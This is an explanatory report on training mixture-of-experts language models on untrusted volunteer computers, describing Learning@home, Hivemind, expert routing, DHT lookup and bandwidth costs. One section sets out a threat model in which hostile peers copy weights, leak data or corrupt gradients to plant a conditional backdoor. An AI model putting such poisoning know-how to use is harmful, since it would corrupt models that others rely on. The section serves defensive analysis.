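# Hosting Mixture-of-Experts Layers on Untrusted Peers

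## Mixture-of-experts models and training on strangers' computers

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network whose layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each input. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) calls this design the de facto standard for large language models. The experts in a layer do not need each other's results, so they can run on different computers owned by different people. In *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*, Ryabinin and Gusev (2020) proposed Learning@home, a system in which volunteers lend ordinary PCs over the internet and each PC stores some of the experts. They wanted to reduce the cost of training. They estimated that the cluster used to train the language model GPT-3 cost more than $250 million, and argued that a hundred thousand desktops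 at $2,500 each, which cost about the same, have far more raw computing power.

The volunteers are strangers to one another, however, and each can inspect, copy or alter whatever is on their own machine. The harm they can do depends heavily on how the model's weights (or parameters, the numbers that training adjusts) are divided between the experts and the rest of the model.

### What a mixture-of-experts layer computes

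Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table called the embedding. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. The feed-forward part then transforms each vector separately, by multiplying it with large matrices of weights and applying a simple nonlinear function in between. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. A vector that one part of the network passes to the next is called an activation.

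A mixture-of-experts layer keeps the attention part but replaces the one feed-forward network with many smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router that picks among them. Lasby and colleagues write the output of such a layer as a weighted sum, which looks like this with i as the index of an expert:

h(x) = Σ gᵢ(x) fᵢ(x), for i in T(x)

Here x is the token's vector, fᵢ is expert i, and T(x) is the set of the k experts with the highest router scores, hence the name top-k routing. The gate value gᵢ(x) is expert i's weight in the sum. The gate values of the chosen experts add up to 1, and every other expert has a gate value of 0. If k is 2 and the router picks experts 3 and 9 with gate values 0.7 and 0.3, the output is 0.7 f₃(x) + 0.3 f₉(x), and no other expert in the layer has to run.

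The amount of arithmetic per token therefore depends on the weights that run, not on the total number of weights. Doubling the number of experts without changing k almost doubles the model's parameters but leaves the arithmetic per token nearly the same. As Lasby and colleagues point out, these models need more parameters than ordinary ("dense") models to reach similar accuracy, and all of those parameters have to be held in memory because the next token might use any of them. Needing more memory rather than more arithmetic is a large part of what makes the design attractive for volunteers, who have plenty of memory between them but very little each.

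Many recent models also have one or more shared experts, which run for every token whatever the router picks. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that without them, many experts would each learn the same general knowledge and waste space on it. Shared experts, like attention and the embedding, are part of the shared layers, meaning all the weights that every token passes through. From here on, "expert" alone means one that the router has to pick.

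Without a correction, training concentrates the work in a few experts. An expert that the router picks often is trained on more tokens, so it improves faster and is picked even more often, until a handful of experts process nearly all the tokens. Pan and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective. Other developers adjust how the router selects experts instead. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), the router in Kimi K3, a large 2026 model, adds a correction term to each expert's score when it selects experts but leaves that term out when it computes the gate values.

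### Where the weights of DeepSeek-V3 are

DeepSeek-V3 is a good example because its dimensions are public and many later models resemble it. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token (DeepSeek-AI, 2024, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*). The first three of its 61 layers have ordinary feed-forward networks. The other 58 have 256 experts each, and the router sends each token to 8 of them (top-8 routing). If the load is well balanced, each expert handles about 8 of every 256 tokens at its layer, or 3%.

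Every activation between layers is a vector of 7,168 numbers. An expert has three matrices. Two of them shrink this vector to 2,048 numbers, and the third expands the result back to 7,168. One expert therefore has 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 weights, or about 44 million. Each layer's router is a single 256 × 7,168 matrix that maps the vector to one score per expert.

*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (Zhang and Su, 2025) goes through the model matrix by matrix. It groups each layer's shared expert with the 256 other experts. Counting the shared experts as part of the shared layers instead, as this report does, gives the following split.

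| Part | Count | Parameters | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 14,848 × 44.0 million | 653.9 billion | 97.4% |
| Routers | 58 × 1.8 million | 0.1 billion | 0.02% |
| Shared: attention | 61 × 187.1 million | 11.4 billion | 1.7% |
| Shared: shared experts | 58 × 44.0 million | 2.6 billion | 0.4% |
| Shared: feed-forward networks of the first three layers | 3 × 396.4 million | 1.2 billion | 0.2% |
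| Shared: embedding and output matrix | 2 × 926.7 million | 1.9 billion | 0.3% |

The parts add up to 671.0 billion weights, which matches DeepSeek's total. The shared layers have 17 billion weights, and all the routers together have about one in every 6,300 of the model's weights.

The shared layers hold only 2.5% of the stored weights but around 44% of the weights used for each token. Each token uses eight experts in each of 58 layers, which together have 20.4 billion weights. The shared layers and routers add about 16.2 billion, leaving out the embedding table, from which a token reads only one row. The total of 36.6 billion matches DeepSeek's figure of 37 billion. At two bytes per weight, the shared layers and routers take up 34 GB, which fits on one server-grade graphics card, while the experts need 1.3 terabytes.

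### Open models of 2026

Newer open models have much the same split, and several are much larger. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes two models with experts in every layer: V4-Pro, with 61 layers of 384 experts, and the smaller V4-Flash. Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3* lists 92 expert layers with 896 experts each, or 82,432 experts in all, with top-16 routing. The Korean model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) has nearly the same layout as DeepSeek-V3, with 60 expert layers instead of 58.

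The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has 192 experts in each of 58 layers and uses eight per layer. Subtracting its active parameters from its total leaves the parameters of the 184 idle experts per layer. This gives 33 million parameters per expert, and so the total for all experts. At the small end, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives an exact parameter count for a model of 31.7 billion.

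| Model | Total | Active per token | In experts | Share in experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 654 billion | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 1.55 trillion | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 277 billion | 98% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 2.72 trillion | 97% |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 676 billion | 98% |
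| K2-Horizon, largest | 379 billion | 24 billion | 368 billion | 97% |
| Indic-first model | 31.7 billion | 3.3 billion | 29.4 billion | 93% |

The small model has a lower share partly because its embedding and output matrices make up 2.8% of its parameters (about 0.9 billion), compared with 0.3% in DeepSeek-V3. The small model's shared experts make up another 1.4%, compared with 0.4% in DeepSeek-V3.

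If anything, the shared layers now account for a larger part of the work. In Kimi K3, the sixteen active experts per layer add up to about 49 billion weights, so more than half of the 104 billion active weights lie outside the experts. Some of those are new kinds of shared weights. For example, all experts in a layer depend on the same two projection matrices, one that compresses each activation from 7,168 to 3,584 numbers before any expert receives it and one that expands the combined result afterwards. DeepSeek-V4 goes the other way with its routers, replacing learned selection in the first three layers with a fixed hash function that assigns experts based on the input token.

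### Three ways to divide the training work

To train a model, a computer runs a batch of text through it, measures the error, and works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the error. Many computers can share this work in three basic ways.

In data parallelism, every computer stores a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. The computers then average their gradients and all make the same update. This is simple, but the weights of DeepSeek-V3 alone take up 1.34 terabytes at two bytes per weight, and the computers have to exchange a gradient for every weight.

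With layer shards (pipeline parallelism, or "model parallel" training in Ryabinin and Gusev's terms), each computer stores a few consecutive layers. It receives activations from the previous computer in the chain and sends its results to the next one, and gradients travel back along the same route. Zhang and Su work through an example that splits DeepSeek-V3 into 16 such stages, the number DeepSeek itself used. Most of these stages have four layers and 46 billion parameters, or 92 GB. Ryabinin and Gusev object that such a chain is fragile, because training stops if a single computer switches off.

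With expert shards, each computer stores some of the experts from one or more layers. Another machine has to hold the router and the shared layers, send each token's vector to the right experts, and add up their outputs. If one expert's output doesn't arrive, the sum loses a term but training can continue.

The size of these pieces affects whether volunteers can train them. Training takes more memory than storage because the computer must also hold the gradients and the running averages used by the update rule. Under Zhang and Su's assumptions, training takes 14 bytes per weight, so one DeepSeek-V3 expert needs about 0.6 GB and one complete expert layer needs 161 GB. Ryabinin and Gusev assume that a volunteer's graphics card has between 2 and 12 GB. A 12 GB card could therefore train a dozen experts with room to spare, but a shard containing even one complete expert layer is more than ten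 times too big for it.

DeepSeek combined these methods, using full copies, layer shards and expert shards together when it trained V3 in its own data center, where it had fast connections and controlled the machines. Ryabinin and Gusev instead assume between a thousand and a million PCs that the trainer doesn't control, on home connections of about 100 megabits per second with delays of 20 to 250 milliseconds. They expect 5% to 20% of the PCs to fail at least once a day.

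### Untrusted peers and three kinds of harm

A peer is a computer in such a network. It is untrusted if the other participants have no reason to rely on its owner's honesty. Most owners may well be honest, but nobody else can tell which ones are, so a cautious design has to allow for any of them being dishonest. An owner has full control of the machine and can read its memory, change its software, and log everything it receives. An owner can also sign up many machines under different names.

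Hostile peers pose a different problem from unreliable ones. The other peers can notice a crashed PC because it stops responding, but a hostile peer can promptly return false numbers, or return correct answers while copying everything it handles. It is therefore useful to distinguish three harms.

The first risk is that a peer copies the weights. A computer normally needs the unencrypted weights in memory to calculate with them, so its owner can save them to disk without leaving any sign in the network traffic. A peer with a full copy has the whole model at once, while a peer with only a layer shard or an expert shard must collect the rest from others. The chances of success differ between the two kinds of shard. Shards copied at different points in training also come from different versions of the model, so they may not work well together. Copying only does harm if the weights are meant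 to stay secret, unlike those of Kimi K3, which anyone can already download.

Corrupted training is a danger for both open and secret models. A hostile peer can send back wrong activations or gradients to make the model worse or to plant a behavior that appears only under certain conditions. If the peers hold full copies of the model, a false gradient enters the average and affects every weight. A peer that holds an expert shard directly controls fewer weights but can set them to anything. The expert's output, scaled by its gate value, then enters the sum h(x) and affects all later layers.

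The remaining harm is leaked data, either training text or, once the model is in service, users' questions. A peer that trains a full copy usually has the text itself. A peer with a shard from the middle of the model receives only activations, so its owner would have to work out the text from them. The host of a layer shard receives activations for every token, whereas the host of a single DeepSeek-V3 expert receives them for roughly one token in 32, chosen by the router.

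## How Learning@home finds, calls and trains remote experts

Every computer in Learning@home runs three programs. The trainer prepares batches of data and passes them through the model. The expert server stores some of the experts and runs them when a trainer sends a request. The third program connects the computer to a directory that all the computers maintain together and that trainers use to find experts.

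No central machine tracks who is online, so for every input and every layer, a trainer has to choose some experts, find the computers that host them, send them the input and combine the outputs that come back. Ryabinin and Gusev call this a decentralized mixture-of-experts layer. Its experts can be any kind of sub-network. In their own language model, each expert is a complete small transformer layer, so the attention weights are inside the experts, whereas in DeepSeek-V3 they belong to the shared layers.

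### Grid addresses

An ordinary router computes one score per expert, which is easy for the 256 experts in a DeepSeek-V3 layer. Ryabinin and Gusev wanted room for millions of experts that join and leave all the time. They gave each expert an address on a grid with d dimensions, written (u₀, ..., u_{d−1}), in which every number lies between 0 and M−1. The router consists of d small linear layers, g₀ to g_{d−1}. Each one multiplies the input vector x by a matrix and produces M scores, one for each position along its dimension. The score of an expert f is the sum of the scores at its address:

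g(x, f) = g₀(x)[u₀] + g₁(x)[u₁] + ... + g_{d−1}(x)[u_{d−1}]

With two dimensions of 256 positions each, the router computes 256 row scores and 256 column scores. An expert in row 40 and column 7 gets the score of row 40 plus the score of column 7. The grid has 256 × 256 = 65,536 cells, so 512 scores are enough to rank that many experts. If the input x has 1,024 numbers, the router needs about half a million weights, instead of the 67 million it would need to score each expert separately. A third dimension would require 768 scores and raise the number of addresses to 16.8 million.

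The saving makes the router less flexible, because it can't score each expert independently. Suppose the experts at (2, 6) and (3, 5) both score 10 for some input. The scores of (2, 5) and (3, 6) come from the same two rows and two columns, so they must add up to 20. At least one of them is therefore 10 or higher, even if that expert handles the input poorly.

Ryabinin and Gusev give the grid more cells than there are experts, so that volunteers who join during training can add new experts. Many cells are therefore empty, and others become empty when a PC switches off. The router's scores don't show which cells are in use.

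### The shared directory

That information is in a distributed hash table (DHT), a lookup table that all the peers store together. Each peer has a random ID, a long binary number. A hash function turns any key, such as the name of an expert, into a number of the same length. To store an entry, a peer sends it to the few peers whose IDs are closest to the hashed key. To read the entry, a peer hashes the key again and looks for the peers with the closest IDs.

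Learning@home uses a DHT design called Kademlia, which BitTorrent also uses. Kademlia measures the distance between two IDs by writing a 1 wherever their binary digits differ and a 0 everywhere else, then reading the result as a binary number. For example, the distance between 1011 and 1001 is 0010, or 2. A peer has addresses for only a few other peers, so it queries those closest to the key. They reply with peers that are closer still, and the search continues until it finds none closer. The number of requests grows with the logarithm of the number of peers, and the base-2 logarithm is about 13 for 10,000 peers and 20 for a million.

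Expert servers must repeatedly announce their experts in the DHT with a timestamp. In Ryabinin and Gusev's experiment code, *learning-at-home* (2020), servers repeat the announcement every 30 seconds by default, and trainers ignore an expert whose last announcement is more than 120 seconds old. A trainer may therefore keep calling a crashed server for up to two minutes. In the paper's design, servers also save the latest expert weights in the DHT so that another peer can take over.

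Most lookups would find nothing if a trainer tried every address on the grid, so the DHT also stores entries for prefixes, the beginnings of addresses. In Ryabinin and Gusev's example with six experts, "ffn.2.6" is the expert in row 2 and column 6 of a layer called "ffn", and an asterisk stands for any column.

| Key in the DHT | Value (each with a timestamp) |
|---|---|
| ffn.1.* | 3 |
| ffn.2.* | 1, 2, 6 |
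| ffn.3.* | 2, 5 |
| the full name of each of the six experts, such as ffn.2.6 | the address of its server |

A single lookup of "ffn.2.*" shows that row 2 has live experts in columns 1, 2 and 6. In a grid with more dimensions, each longer prefix also has an entry, so an expert named "transformer.10.20.30" appears under "transformer.10.*", "transformer.10.20.*" and its full name.

Lists like these are awkward to store in an ordinary DHT. If three servers host the experts in row 2, each one overwrites the list that the previous one stored. The *learning-at-home* code avoids this by storing only a timestamp under each prefix, which shows that the row has at least one live expert but not where. Hivemind, the library that its developers later built for practical use, solves the problem better by allowing a DHT value to be a small table, in which each peer adds its own line without changing the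 others.

### Searching the grid one dimension at a time

The trainer finds the k highest-scoring experts with beam search, which builds candidates step by step and keeps only the best k after each step. This example uses the six experts above, k = 2 and invented scores for one input. Every row other than 1, 2 and 3 is assumed to have a negative score.

| Expert | Row score | Column score | Total |
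|---|---|---|---|
| ffn.1.3 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| ffn.2.1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| ffn.2.2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| ffn.2.6 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| ffn.3.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| ffn.3.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.0 |

The trainer first ranks the rows by score and keeps the best two, row 2 (2.0) and row 3 (1.4). It looks up "ffn.2.*" and "ffn.3.*" and finds five live experts in total. It adds the column scores to get the totals in the table, and keeps ffn.3.5 (3.0) and ffn.2.6 (2.8). Two more lookups return the addresses of their servers.

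The search missed the best expert, ffn.1.3. Its total of 3.9 beats those of both chosen experts, but the trainer had already discarded row 1. The search is exact when every cell has a live expert. Each column then has an expert in each of the k best rows, so an expert in any lower row has at least k higher-scoring experts in its own column and can't be among the top k. Learning@home leaves some cells empty by design, so its search is approximate. A wider beam would help, since the trainer would have found ffn.1.3 if it had kept three rows.

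Empty rows cause a related problem. In the paper's version of the algorithm, the trainer picks its first k rows without checking whether they contain live experts. If row 5 had scored 2.5 but had no live experts, it would have taken one of the two places and supplied no experts. The *learning-at-home* code instead goes down the ranking and looks up one prefix after another until it has found k live ones.

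Each of the d dimensions needs at most k lookups, and each lookup takes a number of requests proportional to log N, so Ryabinin and Gusev give the worst-case number of requests as O(dk log N). With two dimensions, four experts per input and 10,000 peers, that is eight lookups of around 13 requests each, or roughly 100 requests for one input at one layer. A trainer can send many of these requests at the same time, but it must choose the rows before it can look up the columns.

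Checking each prefix separately makes search time depend on how full the grid is. Older documentation for Hivemind gives an average search time of O((k/s) log N), where s is the grid's "sparsity rate", apparently the share of positions that have a live expert. If that reading is right, searching a grid with one position in ten occupied takes about ten times as many lookups as searching a full one. By default, each peer keeps copies of the entries it has stored or found, which avoids repeated searches for popular experts.

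### The forward call

In the *learning-at-home* code, the trainer opens a connection to each chosen expert's server and sends a short label marking a forward request, along with the expert's name and the input vector. The server groups requests from different trainers, because a graphics card processes inputs faster in batches, then runs the expert and returns the outputs. A forward request changes nothing on the server, which doesn't need to store the input afterwards.

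These messages use pickle, a Python format that lets a sender run arbitrary code on the receiving computer. This makes the Learning@home code unsafe to use with strangers, though Ryabinin and Gusev describe it as a testbed for reproducing their experiments, not a finished library.

The trainer combines the outputs in a weighted average. If sⱼ is the total score of expert j, the code computes the gate values with a softmax, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1:

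y = Σ wⱼ fⱼ(x), with wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₘ)

Both sums include only the experts that answered. In the example above, ffn.3.5 and ffn.2.6 have scores of 3.0 and 2.8, which give gate values of 0.55 and 0.45. If the server of ffn.2.6 doesn't answer in time, ffn.3.5 gets a gate value of 1 and its output becomes the output of the whole layer. The shift is smaller with more experts. If four experts would have had gate values of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 but the second one fails, the trainer divides the other three values by their sum, 0.7, which gives 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14.

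When an expert drops out, the output thus stays about the same size, but its content changes. Ryabinin and Gusev compare the effect to dropout, a common training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't rely too much on any of them. They expect experts trained under these conditions to develop overlapping specialties, so that others can partly replace a missing one.

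### The backward call

After the last layer, the trainer computes the loss, which measures the model's error, then works backwards through the layers to compute gradients. At each mixture-of-experts layer, it has G, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output y. The trainer can't update the experts itself because their weights are on other computers, so it sends each expert server a backward request containing the original input x and the gradient for that expert's output, wⱼG. An expert with a gate value of 0.45 therefore receives 0.45G.

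The server runs the expert on x a second time. From the result and the gradient it calculates how each of the expert's weights affected the loss, and changes the weights accordingly. In the simplest case the update is

θⱼ ← θⱼ − η Jⱼᵀ(wⱼG)

where θⱼ stands for the expert's weights, η is the step size and Jⱼ is the matrix of derivatives of the expert's output with respect to its weights. The server also returns the gradient with respect to x. The trainer adds up these gradients from all the experts, adds the part that comes through the router, and continues with the layer below.

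Running the expert twice increases the computation per batch by about a third. In exchange, the server doesn't have to store intermediate results for every request while the trainer takes its batch through the remaining layers and back, which can take seconds over the internet. However, the two runs may not match. If other trainers have updated the expert in the meantime, the server calculates the gradient for a slightly different output from the one the trainer used. According to Hivemind's documentation, backward requests may also arrive in a different order from forward requests or contain different data, and randomness inside an expert, such as dropout, comes out differently in the two runs.

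The expert server chooses the update rule and step size for the expert, and the trainer supplies only x and wⱼG. The trainer never receives the expert's weights or any proof that the server applied the update. The server doesn't receive the loss and has no way to check whether the gradient came from real training data.

The router's weights are on the trainer's computer, and the trainer can work out their gradient without help. For the score sⱼ of an expert that answered, the gradient is

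wⱼ G · (fⱼ(x) − y)

The term in parentheses is the difference between the expert's output and the average. Training raises the expert's score if moving the average toward its output would reduce the loss, and lowers the score otherwise. Experts that the router didn't choose have no output to compare, so the router learns nothing about them from this input. It also learns nothing if only one expert responds, because that expert's output is the average and the difference is zero. Because scores belong to rows and columns, changing the score of ffn.2.6 also changes the scores of the other experts in row 2 or column 6.

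### Asynchronous training and stale gradients

Trainers in Learning@home start new batches before earlier ones finish, because otherwise they would spend most of their time waiting for the network. Ryabinin and Gusev envisage hundreds of batches in progress at once. With many trainers doing this, weights often change between when a trainer uses them and when its gradient arrives. Such a gradient is stale, meaning that it was computed for weights that have since been updated. A little staleness does no great harm, but a lot can slow training or prevent it from converging.

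In a dense model, every batch updates every weight. With 64 trainers that each have one input in progress, around 63 other updates happen between when a trainer reads a weight and when it changes it. In a mixture-of-experts model, an update makes another input's gradient stale only if the two inputs use the same expert. The table shows how often this would happen for the three layer sizes in Ryabinin and Gusev's tests if each input used four experts chosen at random.

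| Experts per layer | Chance that two inputs share an expert | Average number of the 63 other inputs that use a given expert |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 73% | 15.8 |
| 64 | 23% | 3.9 |
| 1,024 | 1.6% | 0.25 |

With 1,024 experts, most gradients would reach an expert that nobody else has changed in the meantime. The paper's digit recognition tests fit this pattern, since long delays hurt the largest mixtures least. But real routers don't choose experts at random, so popular experts go stale faster than in the table. An expert that receives only one input in 256 also has fewer examples to learn from.

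The shared layers' gradients still go as stale as in a dense model, because every input passes through those layers. In the last logged step of one *learning-at-home* test with 64 trainers, 41 other updates were made to the shared weights between the start of the calculation and the update.

### The Hivemind interface

Hivemind keeps the main parts of this design. As of September 2025, its latest code change listed by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, was made on August 3, 2025.

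To host experts, a volunteer starts a Hivemind server and gives it either exact addresses or a pattern such as "myprefix.[0:32].[0:256]", from which the server picks random positions on the grid. Built-in expert types include a feed-forward network and a transformer layer. The server accepts the same forward and backward requests as before, plus requests for information about an expert, such as the shape of its inputs. It updates the expert after every backward batch, re-announces its experts every 30 seconds by default, and can save them to disk. The volunteer can set a limit on the size of gradients, and the server scales down any that exceed it.

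On the trainer's side, the layer is a PyTorch module called RemoteMixtureOfExperts. (PyTorch is the most widely used software for building neural networks.) A developer can put it into a model like any other layer, and it takes care of the search, the calls and the averaging. Hivemind's client has these main settings:

| Setting | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| k_best | how many of the highest-scoring experts to call | none, the developer must choose |
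| k_min | how many experts must answer the forward call | 1 |
| timeout_after_k_min | how many seconds to wait for the rest once k_min have answered | no limit |
| backward_k_min | how many experts must answer the backward call | 1 |
| forward_timeout, backward_timeout | time limits for the two calls | no limit |
| allow_zero_outputs | whether to continue with zeros if no expert answers | no |

Suppose k_best is 4, k_min is 2 and timeout_after_k_min is one second, and the experts answer after 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 5 seconds. The second answer arrives at 0.3 seconds, so the trainer waits until 1.3 seconds, averages the three outputs it has and ignores the slow expert. If some of the three then fail to answer the backward call, the trainer averages the gradients from the rest. By default there is no time limit, so a server that accepts a request and never replies could delay a trainer for a long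 time. Another option checks inputs and outputs for invalid numbers.

A variant called RemoteSwitchMixtureOfExperts follows the Switch Transformer, a Google design that sends each input to only one expert. The variant multiplies the probabilities for each dimension instead of adding scores. If the chosen expert doesn't answer, the layer can pass on its input unchanged.

Hivemind picks one set of experts for each example, whereas most large models, such as DeepSeek-V3, pick experts separately for each token. Hivemind's input normally has three dimensions, for the examples in the batch, the tokens in each example and the numbers in each token's vector. Before it computes the scores, the module averages the input over every dimension except the first and last. For an example of 512 tokens with 1,024 numbers each, the router receives a single vector of 1,024 numbers, the average of all 512 token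 vectors. Each chosen expert still receives all 512 vectors.

Routing whole texts is necessary if the experts are transformer layers, because attention needs the other tokens of the text. It also reduces the number of grid searches per text from 512 to one. But the router cannot send a number and a verb in the same sentence to different experts, so experts have to specialize by topic or language. The host of an expert also sees the activations of entire texts, whereas the host of a DeepSeek-V3 expert would see those of scattered tokens.

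### Keeping the trainers' routers in agreement

Each trainer has its own router, and Ryabinin and Gusev describe no step that keeps the routers the same. Their *learning-at-home* library gives the router new random weights whenever a trainer creates a mixture-of-experts layer, and it has no code for exchanging those weights with other trainers. Two volunteers who followed the project's instructions separately would start with unrelated routers and, at first, send the same input to different experts.

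Training might still work to some extent, since each router would gradually learn from its own gradients which of the shared experts suit which inputs. But it would be harder for the experts to specialize, because each router would sort inputs differently. The project would also end up with as many models as trainers, all built on the same experts, and someone would have to choose which router to publish.

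The digit-recognition tests don't settle the matter, because all 64 trainers share one router. They run on one machine and take turns with a single model in memory. The router computes one score per expert and doesn't use the grid. It also seems to keep its random starting weights throughout, since the trainers update only weights outside the mixture-of-experts layers, and the experts' own update rules cover only the experts. The tests therefore show that experts can learn from stale gradients when the routing is fixed and identical for every trainer, which is easier than training them alongside dozens of routers that are also changing.

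Hivemind's documentation also describes the router as local to the trainer, and RemoteMixtureOfExperts has no setting for synchronizing it. A separate tool in the library could synchronize it. Hivemind's *Quick Start* uses this tool to train a small image classifier, without experts, on several peers that each have a full copy. Each peer updates its copy on its own data. Once the peers have together processed 10,000 examples, they average their weights in the background and start the next round. A new peer first downloads the current weights from another peer. A developer could use the same tool for all the weights that a trainer stores locally, including the router. The routers would diverge during each round, and averaging would bring their weights back together.

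This amounts to data parallelism for the router and the shared layers, with only the experts divided among the peers. Every trainer would need a full copy of the router and shared layers. In Learning@home's language model, that copy is small because attention is inside the experts. In a model like DeepSeek-V3, it would have 17 billion weights and take up about 240 GB, at the 14 bytes per weight that Zhang and Su assume for training. Volunteers with 12 GB graphics cards could host experts for such a model, but they couldn't run a trainer.

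## Test results, network cost and later designs

The 2020 tests of Learning@home were small, and each covered only part of the system. Ryabinin and Gusev measured how fast it runs when messages are slow, how long a trainer takes to find experts, and whether small models can learn from stale gradients. They used a few graphics cards and rented cloud machines, not volunteers' computers.

### Speed over slow connections

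For the speed test, Ryabinin and Gusev built a model from 224 identical blocks and spread them evenly over four GTX 1080 gaming cards. They added a random delay after each block to imitate the internet. One version used feed-forward blocks with about 25 million weights each, or 5.6 billion in total, too many for one card. The other used transformer layers as blocks. They compared Learning@home with a chain of layer shards.

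Learning@home kept nearly all of its speed at average delays approaching 200 milliseconds, while the chain slowed sharply. Learning@home had 64 trainer processes sending requests at once, so the cards could work on some batches while others waited for messages. It also ran each expert a second time in the backward pass, which left memory for more unfinished batches. Without this, transformer layers ran about nine times slower at a delay of 100 milliseconds.

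Ryabinin and Gusev then ran similar tests on three cloud machines, in the western United States, the eastern United States and western Europe. Messages between the machines took 92 milliseconds on average, and the speed was close to that in the simulation.

The simulation delayed messages but did not limit how much data the machines could exchange. According to Ryabinin and Gusev, the speed tests used 100 to 200 megabits per second, mostly for vectors sent between trainers and experts. A volunteer with the 100-megabit connection they assume would have had no bandwidth to spare, even for this small setup.

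A separate test of the expert search ran DHT nodes in the same three cloud regions. Finding the four best experts for a batch of 64 inputs took 317 milliseconds with 100 nodes, 528 with 1,000 and 764 with 10,000. Each tenfold increase added a little over 200 milliseconds, which is consistent with search time growing with the logarithm of the number of nodes. On that trend, a million nodes would need about 1.2 seconds.

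The router can't choose a layer's experts until it has the output of the layer below, so a deep model has to search for experts one layer at a time. With 58 expert layers, as in DeepSeek-V3, and 764 milliseconds per search, the searches would take 44 seconds per batch in the forward pass alone. Storing search results would reduce this time, and other batches could be processed during the searches, but having more batches in progress makes the gradients staler.

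### Learning with delays and missing experts

Ryabinin and Gusev tested learning on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that almost any modern network can learn to recognize. They compared an ordinary network of four feed-forward blocks with three mixture-of-experts networks. The mixture-of-experts networks also had four layers, and each layer used four experts at a time. Each expert was a quarter of the size of an ordinary block, so all the networks did the same amount of arithmetic per image.

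In the slow condition, 64 trainers each took an extra second per batch on average, or 125 milliseconds per layer in each direction. The fast condition had 16 trainers with an average delay of 100 milliseconds. Slow connections hurt all the networks, but the mixtures much less than the ordinary network. In another condition, each expert ignored 10% of requests.

The language test used Transformer-XL, a 2019 transformer design, and WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles with about two million words. The mixture had 16 layers of 16 experts each and sent each input to four experts per layer. Going by the dimensions in the paper, all 256 experts together had fewer than 100 million weights, about as many as two experts in DeepSeek-V3. The test used 32 trainers with an average delay of one second, and again 10% of expert calls failed.

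At that failure rate, all four experts respond in only 66% of cases (0.9⁴). Over 16 layers, only one input in 850 would complete the forward pass without losing an expert. The model still learned, and did better with failures than without them. Ryabinin and Gusev attribute this to the dropout effect, since randomly missing experts kept the model from memorizing its small training set. A model trained on trillions of words has much less chance to memorize them, so the benefit might well disappear at that scale.

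### Traffic for a model like DeepSeek-V3

Ryabinin and Gusev didn't have to deal with a model like DeepSeek-V3, which calls eight experts in each of 58 layers. An activation in DeepSeek-V3 has 7,168 numbers, which take up 14,336 bytes at 16 bits each. For one token at one layer, the trainer sends this vector to eight experts and receives eight vectors back. Over 58 layers, that makes 928 vectors, or 13.3 MB per token.

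The backward pass transfers more data than the forward pass, because each call moves three vectors (the input and two gradients). This adds 1,392 vectors, or 20.0 MB. Training on a single token therefore moves 33.3 MB between the trainer and the expert servers.

In a pipeline of 20 layer shards, a token crosses each of the 19 boundaries twice, once as an activation and once as a gradient. That is 38 vectors, or 0.54 MB, about 61 times less.

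| Arrangement | Vectors per token | Traffic per token |
|---|---|---|
| Remote experts, forward pass only | 928 | 13.3 MB |
| Remote experts, forward and backward | 2,320 | 33.3 MB |
| The same with 8-bit numbers | 2,320 | 16.6 MB |
| The same with 16-bit numbers and one expert per layer, eight times larger | 290 | 4.2 MB |
| Pipeline of 20 layer shards, forward and backward | 38 | 0.54 MB |

These figures assume that every chosen expert is on a different remote server and that the trainer holds the router and all the shared layers. They leave out DHT searches, lost messages, and the traffic needed to keep the trainers' shared layers in agreement. Durbin (2026), in *Parallax*, gives a formula for the forward pass that leads to the same result. Per token, it is

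2 × L × k × (1 − 1/C) × d × b

where L is the number of expert layers, k the number of experts per token, d the length of the vector and b the number of bytes per number. C is the number of sites that share the experts, so 1/C is the chance that a chosen expert is already on the site that needs it. With many sites, that term hardly matters and the formula gives 13.3 MB for DeepSeek-V3.

A hundred thousand PCs with 100-megabit connections can together upload 1.25 terabytes per second. If all the connections ran continuously at full capacity, sending the data for a trillion training tokens would take about ten months with remote experts and five days with the pipeline.

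The graphics cards would be idle for most of that time. An expert in DeepSeek-V3 needs about 350 million operations for one token, including the second forward run. A card that performs 10 trillion operations per second, within the range Ryabinin and Gusev assume for volunteers, finishes them in 35 microseconds. Receiving the three vectors for the job over a 100-megabit connection takes 3.4 milliseconds, around a hundred times as long.

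Ryabinin and Gusev suggest halving the traffic by sending 8-bit numbers. Cruz's *Orion-100B*, a report on a 100-billion-parameter model from the company Macrocosmos, describes much stronger compression, which made activations 64 times smaller at the boundaries between layer shards, from 140.6 to 2.2 MB per transfer. The same ratio would reduce the 33.3 MB to about 0.5 MB. But Orion-100B is a dense model with 15 such boundaries, so it doesn't show whether a model could learn with that much compression around every expert call in 58 layers.

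Kimi K3's built-in compression halves the size of each vector. But the model calls 16 experts in each of 92 layers, so its total network traffic is about 53 MB per token, still more than DeepSeek-V3's.

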